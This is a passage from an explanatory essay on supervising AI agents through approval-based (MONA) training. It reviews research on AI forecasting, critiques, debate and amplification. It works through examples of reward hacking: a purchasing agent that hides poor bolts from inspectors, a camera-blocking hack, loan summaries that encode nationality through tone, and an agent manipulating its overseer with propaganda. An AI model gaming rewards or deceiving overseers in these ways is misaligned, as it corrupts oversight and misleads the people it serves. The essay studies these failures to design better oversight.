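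People with either GPT-4 Turbo assistant were roughly a quarter more accurate than the control group. Surprisingly, the deliberately flawed assistant helped too. People may have ignored its bad advice and used its information, or even its bad advice may have been better than their own guesses. Schoenegger and colleagues caution that outliers affected the results.

A more recent pilot study suggests that there are large differences around the average. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) had people in Berkeley answer forecasting questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with or without an AI model. Ming then grouped those with AI help by how they had used it. The table gives Brier scores multiplied by 100.

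| Forecaster | Number of people | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI models without people | – | 5.5 |

The 42 people with AI help averaged about 13.6, only slightly better than people without it and much worse than the AI models alone. Those who used the AI to check a guess did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. According to Ming, they used the model to support their reasoning when they should have used it to challenge that reasoning.

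The nine people who did best scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing things from another person's perspective. But Ming identified the groups afterwards and two of them are tiny, so the study can't show that the way people used the AI caused the differences. Still, the study describes a realistic danger. A head of purchasing who already likes the cheap bolts may ask an AI whether they are a good choice, get a list of advantages, and become more confident for no good reason.

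What the AI shows people also matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of help for people checking whether statements were true. Most didn't make them more accurate, and showing them the AI's verdict or explanation encouraged them to rely on it too much. Showing them the search results and the evidence the AI had selected did help. In the best arrangement, the AI decided the cases it was confident about, and people judged the rest with this evidence. Overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people judged those cases without help.

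An overseer could follow this advice by asking the agent for the coating's thickness and salt-spray test results instead of asking whether it recommends the bolts. She would still have to decide how much these prove, because the evidence for a forecast is always incomplete, while a fact-checker can often find a document that settles the question.

Better forecasts also don't guarantee better decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a trial in a bakery business where AI support made sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but lowered sales. An overseer who judged the assistant by its forecasting errors would have missed the drop in sales.

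### Critiques

AI help can also give the overseer a reason to reject an action without forecasting its results. A *critique* is a list of specific flaws, such as "the quote gives a coating of 3 micrometers, and these machines stand outdoors." The overseer may be able to check such a flaw even if she would never have thought of it.

Two studies from OpenAI measured how much AI critiques help. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read critiques by an AI model. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues trained a model to find mistakes in programs. It caught more than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported mistakes that weren't there. People working with the model caught about as many real mistakes as the model did alone,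 with fewer false alarms.

Saunders and colleagues also found signs that their models could sometimes tell a bad answer from a good one but couldn't, or didn't, explain what was wrong. This matters for approval-based training because the helper's detection of a flaw doesn't affect the overseer's rating unless the helper reports it.

The programs and summaries in these studies already contained their flaws. A critic can find a mistake in a program by reading it. A critic can also find the coating's thickness by reading the quote, but has to infer that thin coatings fail outdoors. Critiques should therefore help most when a known mechanism connects a visible feature of the action to the harm.

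### Debate before a judge

A single critic might mislead the overseer, so Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge. In the purchasing example, one system defends the order and the other says the bolts will corrode. If the defender replies that the coating is thick enough, the critic can quote the supplier's data sheet, and the dispute then depends on one number that the head of purchasing can read for herself. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one, because an opponent can always attack its weakest point.

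The proposal comes with a mathematical result. A judge who can do only limited checking can directly verify answers to problems in the class called NP. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can decide problems in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is probably much larger. Roughly, the judge has to follow only one branch of a huge tree of possible arguments, because the debaters choose the branch that matters.

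Researchers have tested debate mostly with questions about stories that the debaters can read and the judge can't. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) used human debaters. Its judges answered 84% of the questions correctly after a debate and 74% after talking to a single adviser who might be defending the wrong answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used AI debaters.

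| Judge | Accuracy without a debate | Accuracy with a debate |
|---|---|---|
| AI model weaker than the debaters | 48% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate when the debaters became more persuasive. That is reassuring, because Wen and colleagues found that training models to persuade raters without an opponent made people worse at spotting wrong answers.

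In these experiments, though, the judge lacked a text that both debaters had. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), with AI models as judges. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every task. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, but results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where everyone had the same information.

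This suggests that debate is good at passing on what a debater knows. It could help an overseer when an engineer, or a model trained on engineering textbooks, knows that thin zinc corrodes. There is less evidence that it can help people work out something that no text contains.

Debate may also work poorly for long forecasts. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem of *obfuscated arguments*, in which a debater gives a long argument containing a mistake, and the opponent knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the mistake. Suppose a forecast that the bolts are safe has 20 steps, each 97% likely to hold if the earlier ones do. The chance that they all hold is only 54%. No single step is clearly faulty, so an honest opponent would have to persuade the judge that the whole chain is weak.

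Ngo expected judges of such debates to gain a lot from seeing an action's results. Under MONA, judges have to rate the action before they can see its results, so the debaters have to argue from evidence that already exists.

### An overseer made of many copies

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei described *iterated amplification*, a method meant to make the overseer more capable than any single helper. The head of purchasing wants to know whether the bolts could cause serious trouble within ten years, so she divides the question into smaller ones and gives each to a copy of an AI model. One copy looks up where the machines will stand, another how fast zinc corrodes there, and a third how many bolts must fail before a machine becomes dangerous. She then combines their answers into one that neither she nor any single copy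 could have given alone.

Developers then train a new model to give the combined answer directly. The next round uses copies of this better model, so the overseer can take on harder questions, and the process repeats. In the 2018 experiments, models learned to solve five algorithmic problems this way, such as finding the shortest path through a network, without seeing the correct answers. A simple program took the human's place, because the right way to divide up these problems was known. Dividing up a forecast is harder, and it works only if somebody, human or AI, thinks to ask about zinc.

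Shah hopes that amplification can keep the overseer ahead of the agent. In his exchange with Ngo, he described a slow, powerful overseer and a fast, somewhat weaker agent. For example, the head of purchasing and a hundred copies of a model might spend a day on one rating, while the agent has to choose a supplier in seconds. In a debate, the judge and one debater together oversee the other debater. The agent could then become better than any person while remaining worse than its overseer, and it could still find strategies that the overseer hadn't thought of but would recognize as good.

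Shah accepted that the plan depends on this lead. If the agent became more capable than its overseer, he wouldn't expect short-sighted training to do much better than ordinary RL at giving it the right goals. Ngo replied that their disagreement depended on what happens during amplification, which neither of them had settled. The experiments on reading questions and algorithms don't settle it either, because their tasks didn't require anyone to foresee the consequences of an action.

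A hundred copies of the model can check a hundred consequences that the agent had no time to consider, which should help with combined harms and with facts that need looking up. But extra time doesn't by itself add knowledge. If nothing in the model's training suggests that a coating is dangerous, all hundred copies may label it safe.

### When the helper has the same blind spots

Even a helper that catches most harms may miss the ones the agent proposes. Suppose a model can recognize 80% of hidden harms, and 1,000 of the orders available to the purchasing agent contain one. The agent, built on this model, has learned to avoid the 800 orders it recognizes as harmful, since a reviewer would object to them. It might still propose the other 200. A helper that is a copy of the same model would recognize none of those 200. A different model that also recognizes 80% of harms, but whose mistakes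 are unrelated, would catch about 160.

Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. So buying the helper from another company is probably useful, but less so than the example suggests.

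AI judges also favor their own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) found that language models grading summaries tended to score their own higher than others, even when people thought they were equally good. An overseer who asks such a model to compare the agent's plan with an engineer's may therefore get a biased answer, especially if the agent runs on the same model.

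Combining many forecasters doesn't remove a mistake they share. In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, averaging people's forecasts improved them, especially at 25 years, because individual errors partly canceled out. But in the summer tournament Wilson describes, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best bots. The poor score is probably due in large part to weak bots, and some of it may be due to bots making similar mistakes. An overseer gains little by adding AI opinions unless they are good and differ from those she already has.

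### Slow, diffuse and novel harms

The evidence is thinnest for the harms that are hardest to catch. For slow harm, Tetlock and colleagues have scored human forecasts over 25 years, but a 25-year forecast that an AI system makes today can't be scored until 2051. Old predictions by people aren't a good substitute for new tests. When Open Philanthropy looked into past long-range forecasts, it found that many were too vague to score and that the information needed to check others was often missing.

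Forecasting tournaments provide almost no evidence about diffuse harm. Their questions cover things that someone already measures and reports, such as gasoline prices or election results, not whether an action will make each of a million people 0.00001 units worse off. An AI system could multiply such a loss by the number of people far more reliably than a busy overseer could, but it would first need an estimate of the loss, and nobody has shown that AI systems can estimate effects that small.

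Forecasting tournaments also leave out the hardest part of foreseeing a novel harm, which is thinking of the question. A forecaster who is asked whether a certain country will test a nuclear weapon already knows which event to consider. In 1930, nobody had asked whether a refrigerant could damage the ozone layer. A system could match the superforecasters on every tournament question and still never think of the question an overseer needed.

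The record of AI forecasting suggests that good forecasters can be badly wrong when the past is a poor guide. Alexander notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI had solved one by November.

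Researchers could test foresight about novel harms by training a model only on texts from before 1930, describing Freon to it, and asking what might go wrong. To succeed, the model would have to suggest, without a hint, that Freon might damage the ozone layer. It would also have to avoid raising a hundred equally alarming possibilities about every harmless chemical, since an overseer couldn't act on them all.

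## When better prediction brings outcome optimization back

Better forecasts can also undo the protection that approval-based training offers. Suppose the head of purchasing gets an AI system that predicts the results of an order far better than she can, and she rates each action by the system's forecast without knowing the reasons behind it. The agent then earns approval for any action with a good forecast, including tricks she would reject if she understood them. This is *outcome optimization*, in which training selects actions by their actual or simulated results, whether or not the overseer understands how the actions produce those results.

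### How a forecast teaches a trick

Suppose the company scores the agent by the money each order saves, provided the bolts pass inspection. An honest order saves 10. The agent can record savings of 30 in three steps. It asks the supplier to pack the bolts in two crates, accepts a discount on the second crate, which the supplier fills with poor bolts, and sends only the first crate to the inspectors. If it skips any step, the order saves 10.

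The head of purchasing, using her own judgment, rates two crates the same as one because she sees no advantage in the second. A system that forecasts recorded savings scores two crates higher, by an amount that depends on how likely the agent is to finish the trick. If the agent takes each remaining step with probability $q$, the forecast is $10+20q^2$ after the first step, $10+20q$ after the second and 30 after the third.

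| Chance that the agent takes each remaining step | Forecast after asking for two crates | Forecast after accepting the discount | Forecast after sending one crate to the inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.2 | 12 | 30 |
| 50% | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| 90% | 26.2 | 28 | 30 |

At first the agent has most to gain from the last step, which is worth 30, compared with 10 for skipping it, so it learns that step first. If the system's forecasts keep up with the agent's behavior, the forecast for accepting the discount rises next, and then the forecast for the two crates. Ordinary RL passes credit backward in much the same way. Many RL programs train a second model to predict future reward and use its predictions to evaluate actions.

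Freezing the system would stop its forecasts from rising, but it wouldn't solve the problem, because the forecasts would stay at the values in the top row, where every step of the trick still beats the honest alternative. A lead of 0.2 is small, but with enough training it could make the trick a habit.

The formula for approval shows what has gone wrong. Better forecasts correct the probabilities the overseer gives to possible futures, but not her opinions of those futures. With perfect forecasts, her approval would be

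$$r^{A}(a)=\sum_{f} P(f\mid a)\,\hat V(f)$$

Here $P(f\mid a)$ is the true probability of a future, and $\hat V(f)$ is how good that future looks to the overseer when the system describes it. The full expression is the average reward she would give if she waited for the results and rated those instead. The future with two crates looks good because it includes a cheap order and a clean inspection report.

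Better forecasts therefore help against harms the overseer would recognize on seeing them, such as rusted bolts, but can make things worse when a harm looks like a success.

### Six ways to build approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways an overseer can arrive at her rating, ordered roughly from most to least safe. They expect that approval that depends more on outcomes will usually produce higher measured rewards and less safety. The table applies each method to the agent's request for two crates.

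| How the overseer arrives at her rating | Her rating of the two crates | What she lets through |
|---|---|---|
| She predicts how she would finish the task herself and asks whether the action would help | No higher than one crate, since one is all she needs | Harms hidden in her own plan, such as a thin coating |
| She predicts how useful the action will be to the agent, without seeing what it does next | No higher, unless she sees a reason for two | Steps that only seem useful |
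| She relies on a more powerful predictor, such as a market or a research team | Higher if the predictor expects higher savings | Tricks that the predictor understands and she doesn't |
| She finishes the task herself in a realistic simulator and uses the reward she gets | Higher if she might send only one crate to the inspectors | Tricks that she might complete by accident |
| She has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Higher once the agent can complete the trick | Any trick that works in the simulator |
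| She has the agent finish the task in the real environment | Higher once the agent can complete the trick | Everything that ordinary RL would reward |

The safest method is also the most restrictive, because the overseer must be able to carry out the whole plan herself. In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues instead had the overseer predict how useful an action would be to the agent. This lets her approve steps she couldn't build on herself, but only as far as she understands why they help.

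Finishing the task in a simulator protects the overseer only from tricks that she is very unlikely to complete. She would never cheat on purpose, but she could complete a trick by mistake. Suppose she accepts the discount and, 40% of the time, sends only the first crate to the inspectors because she is busy. If she catches the poor bolts the rest of the time and saves the usual 10, the two crates earn an average of 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 10 = 18. Training then favors two crates, along with anything that makes her more likely to overlook the second one, such as a label that suggests someone has already checked it.

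If the agent finishes the task in a perfect simulator, its incentives are much like those of ordinary RL. Real simulators leave things out, which can help. If the simulator treats every order as a single batch of equal quality, the trick with the crates has no effect there, so the agent doesn't learn it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this better than nothing, but they note that a developer could just as well run ordinary RL in the simulator. Omissions can also hide harms, since an agent can't learn to avoid corrosion in a simulator that doesn't model it.

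The ranking is mostly a prediction. Heath built several kinds of approval for Camera Dropbox, including noisy and deliberately wrong versions of perfect approval, but left approval based on simulated outcomes for future work. Farquhar and colleagues tested one version of this last kind.

### Simulated loan decisions

The researchers reused their loan task. In the original version, a model rated each of the MONA agent's summaries, and the agent ignored nationality. In the new version, a *frozen* model, one that training no longer changes, made the loan decision based on the summary. The reward for that decision became the approval for the summary.

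This looks like a sensible precaution. The frozen model can't adapt to the agent, so the two can't develop a private code the way an agent trained with ordinary RL can with its later self. The idea resembles the decoupled approval that Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, which is also meant to keep an agent from benefiting by influencing later feedback.

The hack still came back, because the agent quickly learned to express nationality through the tone of the summary and the frozen model responded to that tone. Changing only the nationality on an application again changed the results.

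One-step training was no protection. A decision based on cash flow alone earns at most 0.4 on average. If the frozen model follows a cheerful or gloomy tone 85% of the time, a summary whose tone matches the applicant's nationality earns 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. The agent gets all of this as approval for its first step, so no credit has to pass back from the second.

The summaries from the main experiment were much less useful for steering a reader. Farquhar and colleagues gave a frozen model the summaries written by the ordinary MONA agent, and the frozen model earned about half as much from them as the agent did. The agent had learned to write neutral summaries and to make good decisions from them.

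The experiment covers a single task with two steps, and tone is an easy way to influence a language model, so we can't infer how often simulated outcomes would bring hacking back elsewhere. But hacking came back here even though every loan decision behind the approval was simulated, which shows that avoiding real outcomes isn't enough to prevent it.

### Markets that predict the score

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, so the price serves as a forecast. An overseer could open a market on how well the agent will score after a given action and use the price as her approval.

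Farquhar and colleagues describe what might happen in the loan task. Some traders notice the nationality hidden in the tone of a summary and realize that the agent will make the rewarded decision. They buy, the price rises, and the overseer approves the summary. The traders make money by predicting the score, so they have no reason to mention that the agent is discriminating. The researchers call this a principal-agent problem, meaning that the people doing a job have different aims from the person who wants it done. A research team hired to forecast the score would create the same problem unless it also reported how the agent would earn that score.

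The MONA team has become more cautious about such forecasts. In a January 2025 blog post, three of the researchers listed a prediction market among the acceptable bases for approval, alongside a large forecasting exercise and thousands of hours of research. The paper also lists prediction markets as an option at one point, and says the main thing to avoid is basing approval on the actual outcome of the agent's action. However, its discussion of the six methods includes the warning about traders. About three months later, the team wrote that an overseer must not use a highly accurate simulator, such as a prediction market, to see the future and then rate whether she likes it.

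The early rule restricted information by its source and excluded only what really happened. The later rule restricts how information reaches the rating, allowing feedback from the future only through paths that a trusted person can imagine and approve of. The later rule fits the loan experiment better, since the early one would have allowed the frozen model's simulated decisions.

A market could still be useful if the overseer asked it a narrower question, such as whether more than 1% of these bolts will fail within ten years. She would then decide which harm to ask about and get only its probability from the traders. This isn't completely safe either, because a market has to pay out on something people can observe, so the traders would be forecasting *recorded* failures. An action that made record-keeping less likely would lower the forecast.

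Ought's mixed proposal has a similar weakness. It uses predicted results only to choose between options that the overseer finds about equally good. She sees no difference between one crate and two, so the choice depends on the predicted results, which are better for the trick.

### Perfect approval for a flawed reward

The most precise version of the problem is in the theorem by Farquhar and colleagues that seems to support MONA most strongly. If approval is ideal, meaning it always equals the total reward that the best possible policy would go on to collect, one-step choices are optimal for the whole episode.

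But "best" here means best according to the environment's reward. If that reward has a flaw, the optimal policy exploits it, and ideal approval leads the agent to the same exploit one step at a time.

In Camera Dropbox, the agent should push one box into a hole but can block the camera and push in two. Suppose the intended route takes 5 moves, the hack takes 15, and each move carries a penalty of 0.01.

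| What the agent does | Reward the environment gives | Reward the designers intended |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes in one box | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 |
| Blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes | 2 − 0.15 = 1.85 | 1 − 1 − 0.15 = −0.15 |

An overseer who perfectly forecast the left-hand column would approve of every move toward blocking the camera. The MONA agent behaved well because the approval it received came from a policy that was optimal for the right-hand column. The researchers could calculate that policy because they had written down what they really wanted, which developers usually can't do for a purchasing agent.

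Under the paper's second guarantee, an agent whose approval comes from an expert's future reward will do at least as well as the expert. This guarantee has the same weakness. In the loan experiment with simulated decisions, the frozen model served as the expert. The agent could improve on the frozen model's usual reward by choosing summaries that steered that model, and the theorem does not distinguish this from any other improvement.

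MONA's protection against a trick depends partly on the overseer not expecting the trick to work. She loses that protection if she learns only that the trick works, but if she also learns why, she can reject it.

### Ngo's equivalence, taken further

Ngo's algebra converts any set of approval ratings into a reward that makes the same behavior optimal under ordinary RL. This reward is the rating of the current action minus the discounted rating of the best action at the next step. The conversion seems to show that optimizing for approval is equivalent to optimizing for outcomes.

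Adding up this reward over an episode shows what it encourages. Most terms cancel, and the total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}R_t=r^{A}(s_0,a_0)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t}\left[\max_{a'}r^{A}(s_t,a')-r^{A}(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The agent gets the rating of its first action, minus a penalty whenever it later takes an action rated below the top one, so it gains nothing by moving into a situation where high ratings are easy to get.

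In the earlier example, the overseer rated the cheap supplier 7, the best action at the next step would get 5, and $\gamma$ was 0.9. Now suppose choosing this supplier would dazzle her into rating the next action 50. The converted reward for choosing the supplier falls to 7 − 45 = −38. The agent then collects 45 from the next step, bringing the total back to 7. If a developer fed the unconverted ratings into ordinary RL, dazzling her would raise the total from 11.5 to 52.

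The equivalence is correct, but it doesn't show that MONA offers no protection. The conversion removes the agent's incentive to set up easy ratings, just as MONA does. Ngo also noted that the equivalence holds only if the agent can't influence the training setup. If the agent can raise its own feedback at certain steps, ordinary RL teaches it to seek out those steps, while one-step training mostly doesn't.

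Another researcher objected that the same algebra would convert even random ratings of actions into a reward, yet nobody would conclude that an agent trained on random ratings will seek power. Whether the agent seeks power depends on how the overseer produces the ratings.

The equivalence is still a useful warning here, because if the overseer bases her ratings on accurate forecasts of recorded savings, the agent is being rewarded for recorded savings, with all the flaws of that measure. A participant in the same discussion gave the example of an agent that collects berries. A human overseer wouldn't approve of building equipment to fool her, but a far-sighted agent that wanted her approval might find that building it led to more approval later. If developers then trained a second agent, one step at a time, to imitate the first, the second would learn to build the equipment too, because one-step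 training gives no protection when the source of the ratings is itself optimizing for outcomes.

### The novelist's hidden message

Ngo's second argument concerns an overseer who forecasts well and has no such flawed formula. He claims that if her foresight is good enough to train a competitive agent, it is also good enough to let the agent manipulate her.

His example is an agent that writes bestselling novels. To keep it from manipulating anyone, the developers let it write only one paragraph at a time, and an overseer rates each paragraph. The agent plans a good novel that also contains a lot of pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If she does this well, her prediction contains the propaganda, and reading it influences her. She rates the first paragraph a little higher as a result, and training reinforces the agent's planning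 to manipulate her.

The overseer might try to predict only that the book will contain propaganda, without working out what it will say. But Ngo asks how she would know that the propaganda isn't part of what makes the book sell. To find out, she would have to study the propaganda closely. He also assumes that she can't recognize in advance which passages will manipulate her, because if she could, she wouldn't need one-step training to protect her.

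Ngo doubts that a less detailed forecast could leave out the manipulation and keep everything useful, because engineering usually depends on finer details than persuasion does. An overseer who trains an agent to build a rocket can't approve of making particular nuts and bolts unless she knows months ahead that the rocket will need them. He thinks a forecast that precise could probably also reproduce a persuasive message.

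Shah replied that somebody has to predict long-term effects, since nobody can wait a hundred years to rate an action. He would rather have people make these predictions, with help from AI, than the agent, because nobody can yet trust an agent to choose what people would consider good. His point about habits and norms also applies, since an editor can reject a paragraph for being preachy without considering its effect on sales.

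Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out an exception. If developers train an agent to do what a capable overseer would do and score it only by how closely it matches her, nobody evaluates the consequences of its plan, so the agent can't use the plan to manipulate the evaluation. Ngo accepted this but didn't expect such imitation to compete with other methods.

Ngo's rocket example seems weaker than his novel example. A forecast of a rocket can list every part without containing anything that would change the overseer's mind about AI, but an accurate forecast of a novel, speech or advertisement contains the persuasive text itself. AI help makes this case more realistic. An unaided editor can't foresee three hundred pages from one paragraph, but an AI system could write a likely version of them for her to read. She would be safer reading a list of the book's themes and claims,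 although whoever wrote the list could slant it.

### Waiting to see what happens

An overseer can learn about an action's results from what the action did, from a simulation of it, or from what happened after similar past actions. These sources differ in how easily the agent can use them to raise its own ratings.

The overseer will be most tempted to use actual results because they are the most informative. If the purchasing agent sends a supplier an email that might be clever or rude, the supplier's reply will help the overseer decide which it was.

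Ngo considered a compromise he called *semi-myopia*. The overseer waits until the episode ends, looks at everything that happened, and then rates each action separately. Training still passes no credit between steps. The overseer can judge a speech after hearing how the audience responds, or a business idea after someone has tried it. If the agent changes its plan as soon as she starts watching closely, she can conclude that the original plan was probably manipulative and rate it lower.

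Shah pointed out that this would be easy to arrange, because most RL programs don't use any rewards until the episode is over. But Ngo saw that it also gives up much of the protection. If a series of actions fools the overseer into thinking the final situation is wonderful, she will rate all of them highly. In the purchasing example, she sees savings of 30 and a clean report, so she approves of the two crates, the discount and the single inspection, crediting each of them for the final result.

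Semi-myopia extends the horizon to the point when the overseer stops watching. She would catch bolts that fail on delivery, but training would also reward any trick that succeeds before she stops watching. She would miss bolts that corrode two years later unless she waited two years. Shah advises letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action. That wait is only one step long, which leaves little room for a trick to work.

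### Hindsight from a simulation

Liang and colleagues simulate the outcome instead of waiting for it. In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, their remedy for the shopping chatbot's false claims, evaluators see the simulated outcome before giving a rating.

Showing the evaluator the simulated purchase reverses the ratings for the shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution. A false promise of 8K makes the shopper happy at first but leads to a purchase that scores −1. An honest answer that neither television has it may disappoint the shopper, who then buys nothing, for a score of 0.

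The method produced significantly more useful advice than training on immediate ratings did, both in three tasks where an AI system advises people and in experiments with human participants, and users remained highly satisfied. Liang and colleagues also found evidence that the improvement carried over to other tasks. They warn that a simple simulated follow-up may not be enough when a process has many stages and consequences interact over a long time, and they suggest simulations that adapt to the situation.

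Simulated hindsight helps when the harm is visible in the simulated outcome to someone who knows what to object to. The shopper could see that the television lacked 8K, which was the harm that mattered. In the loan experiment, however, simulated outcomes brought the hack back because the simulated decision came with a score for matching the rewarded answer, and that score hid the discrimination.

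The overseer's foresight also extends only as far as the simulation does. If the head of purchasing watched a simulated first month with the cheap bolts, she would rate them more confidently and be just as wrong. Simulating ten years outdoors would help only if the programmers had included corrosion.

### Approving what has worked before

An overseer who never sees the result of an action, real or simulated, still knows how similar actions turned out. She could hardly do her job without this knowledge, but Christiano worried that it could bring back outcome optimization.

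He was discussing an overseer who approves only of actions she can see are good. He noted that she will sometimes think an action is good simply because similar ones have gone well. If she refuses to reason this way, the agent becomes much less useful, since people often know that something works long before they know why. But reasoning this way may lead her to reward tricks, even though she knows nothing about how the particular action will turn out.

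Someone in the discussion gave the example of defending a computer network with an imperfect attack detector. Suppose a company tries 100 defenses. Five stop the attacks, two only hide the attacks from the detector, and the other 93 let through attacks that the detector reports. The company remembers the seven defenses after which the detector reported nothing, and recommends them. Defenses that only hide attacks were 2% of those it tried but are 29% of those it recommends.

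As the same person pointed out, a human defender without any AI could make this mistake. But Christiano had already said that when people make sophisticated decisions themselves, they usually understand why those decisions work, unless they were lucky or ran a very powerful search. RL is a powerful search, so its successes deserve more suspicion.

The value of a record of past cases therefore depends on how the record came about. A company that has inspected its bolts outdoors for thirty years can learn a lot from the record, because nobody was choosing bolts to make the inspections look good. A record of the purchasing agent's own successful orders is much less trustworthy, because the agent's training has favored orders that look successful, whatever made them look that way.

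The labels on past cases matter too. The learned overseer in Heath's experiments could mark down the hack only because someone had already identified it in past episodes. If the same kind of model had learned only from recorded reward, it would have approved of blocking the camera. Heath acknowledges that the problem of oversight remains in another form when a learned model replaces perfect approval.

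### When help raises the ceiling

These cases suggest three conditions under which AI help lets an overseer block more harm without teaching the agent new tricks.

The help should predict what she would endorse if she understood the action, not the agent's score or how satisfied she will be with a result that may deceive her. For the two crates, it should predict whether she would still approve if she knew what was in the second one. A developer could train a system to make such predictions by having people investigate a sample of actions for days and recording their final decisions. The system would still inherit anything the investigators missed.

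Christiano suggested a demanding standard for this, under which a reward only has to capture people's preferences as far as the agent can tell. If two actions have the same expected reward, the agent shouldn't be able to predict which one people would prefer. Approval fails this standard if the agent knows that the second crate contains poor bolts and the overseer doesn't. It passes if neither knows that the coating will corrode, so even this standard leaves the foresight ceiling in place for harms that neither foresees.

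The help should also come with reasons she can check. If the system reports only that two crates will save 30, she doesn't learn why. If it adds that the inspectors will see only the first crate, she can call the supplier, ask about the second and reject the plan. She can make it a rule to raise a rating only for benefits whose cause she has checked.

She can be less strict about which warnings she acts on. If a system with a good record predicts a 30% chance that an order will lead to a recall but can't explain why, lowering the order's rating doesn't reward a trick for producing high savings. Lowering it does give the agent a reason to prefer actions that the system fails to warn about, so she would have to watch for actions that escape a warning only because they confuse the system.

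Finally, the system that helps the overseer shouldn't learn from this agent's results. If it updates on them, it can pass credit back to the beginning of a trick, as in the example with the crates. Developers can prevent this by freezing the system before the agent's training starts and using records from before the agent existed. They would also have to avoid replacing it halfway through with whichever version best predicts the agent's scores.

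Meeting only one of these conditions isn't enough.

| Source of help | Predicts what the overseer would endorse | Gives reasons she can check | Doesn't learn from this agent's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system that explains why thin zinc corrodes outdoors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A simulated purchase that reveals a missing feature | Yes, if the feature is what matters | Yes | Yes |
| A frozen model's simulated loan decisions | No | No | Yes |
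| A market on the agent's score, open during training | No | No | No |

No experiment on MONA has tested the conditions together, and they can keep an overseer from rewarding a good choice. Suppose an AI system has analyzed millions of old orders and correctly predicts that one supplier's bolts will last longest, but neither the system nor anyone else can explain why. An overseer who follows the rule about benefits gives the agent no extra credit for choosing that supplier. She can still ask for a corrosion test, and if the bolts pass, she has a reason to approve the next order.
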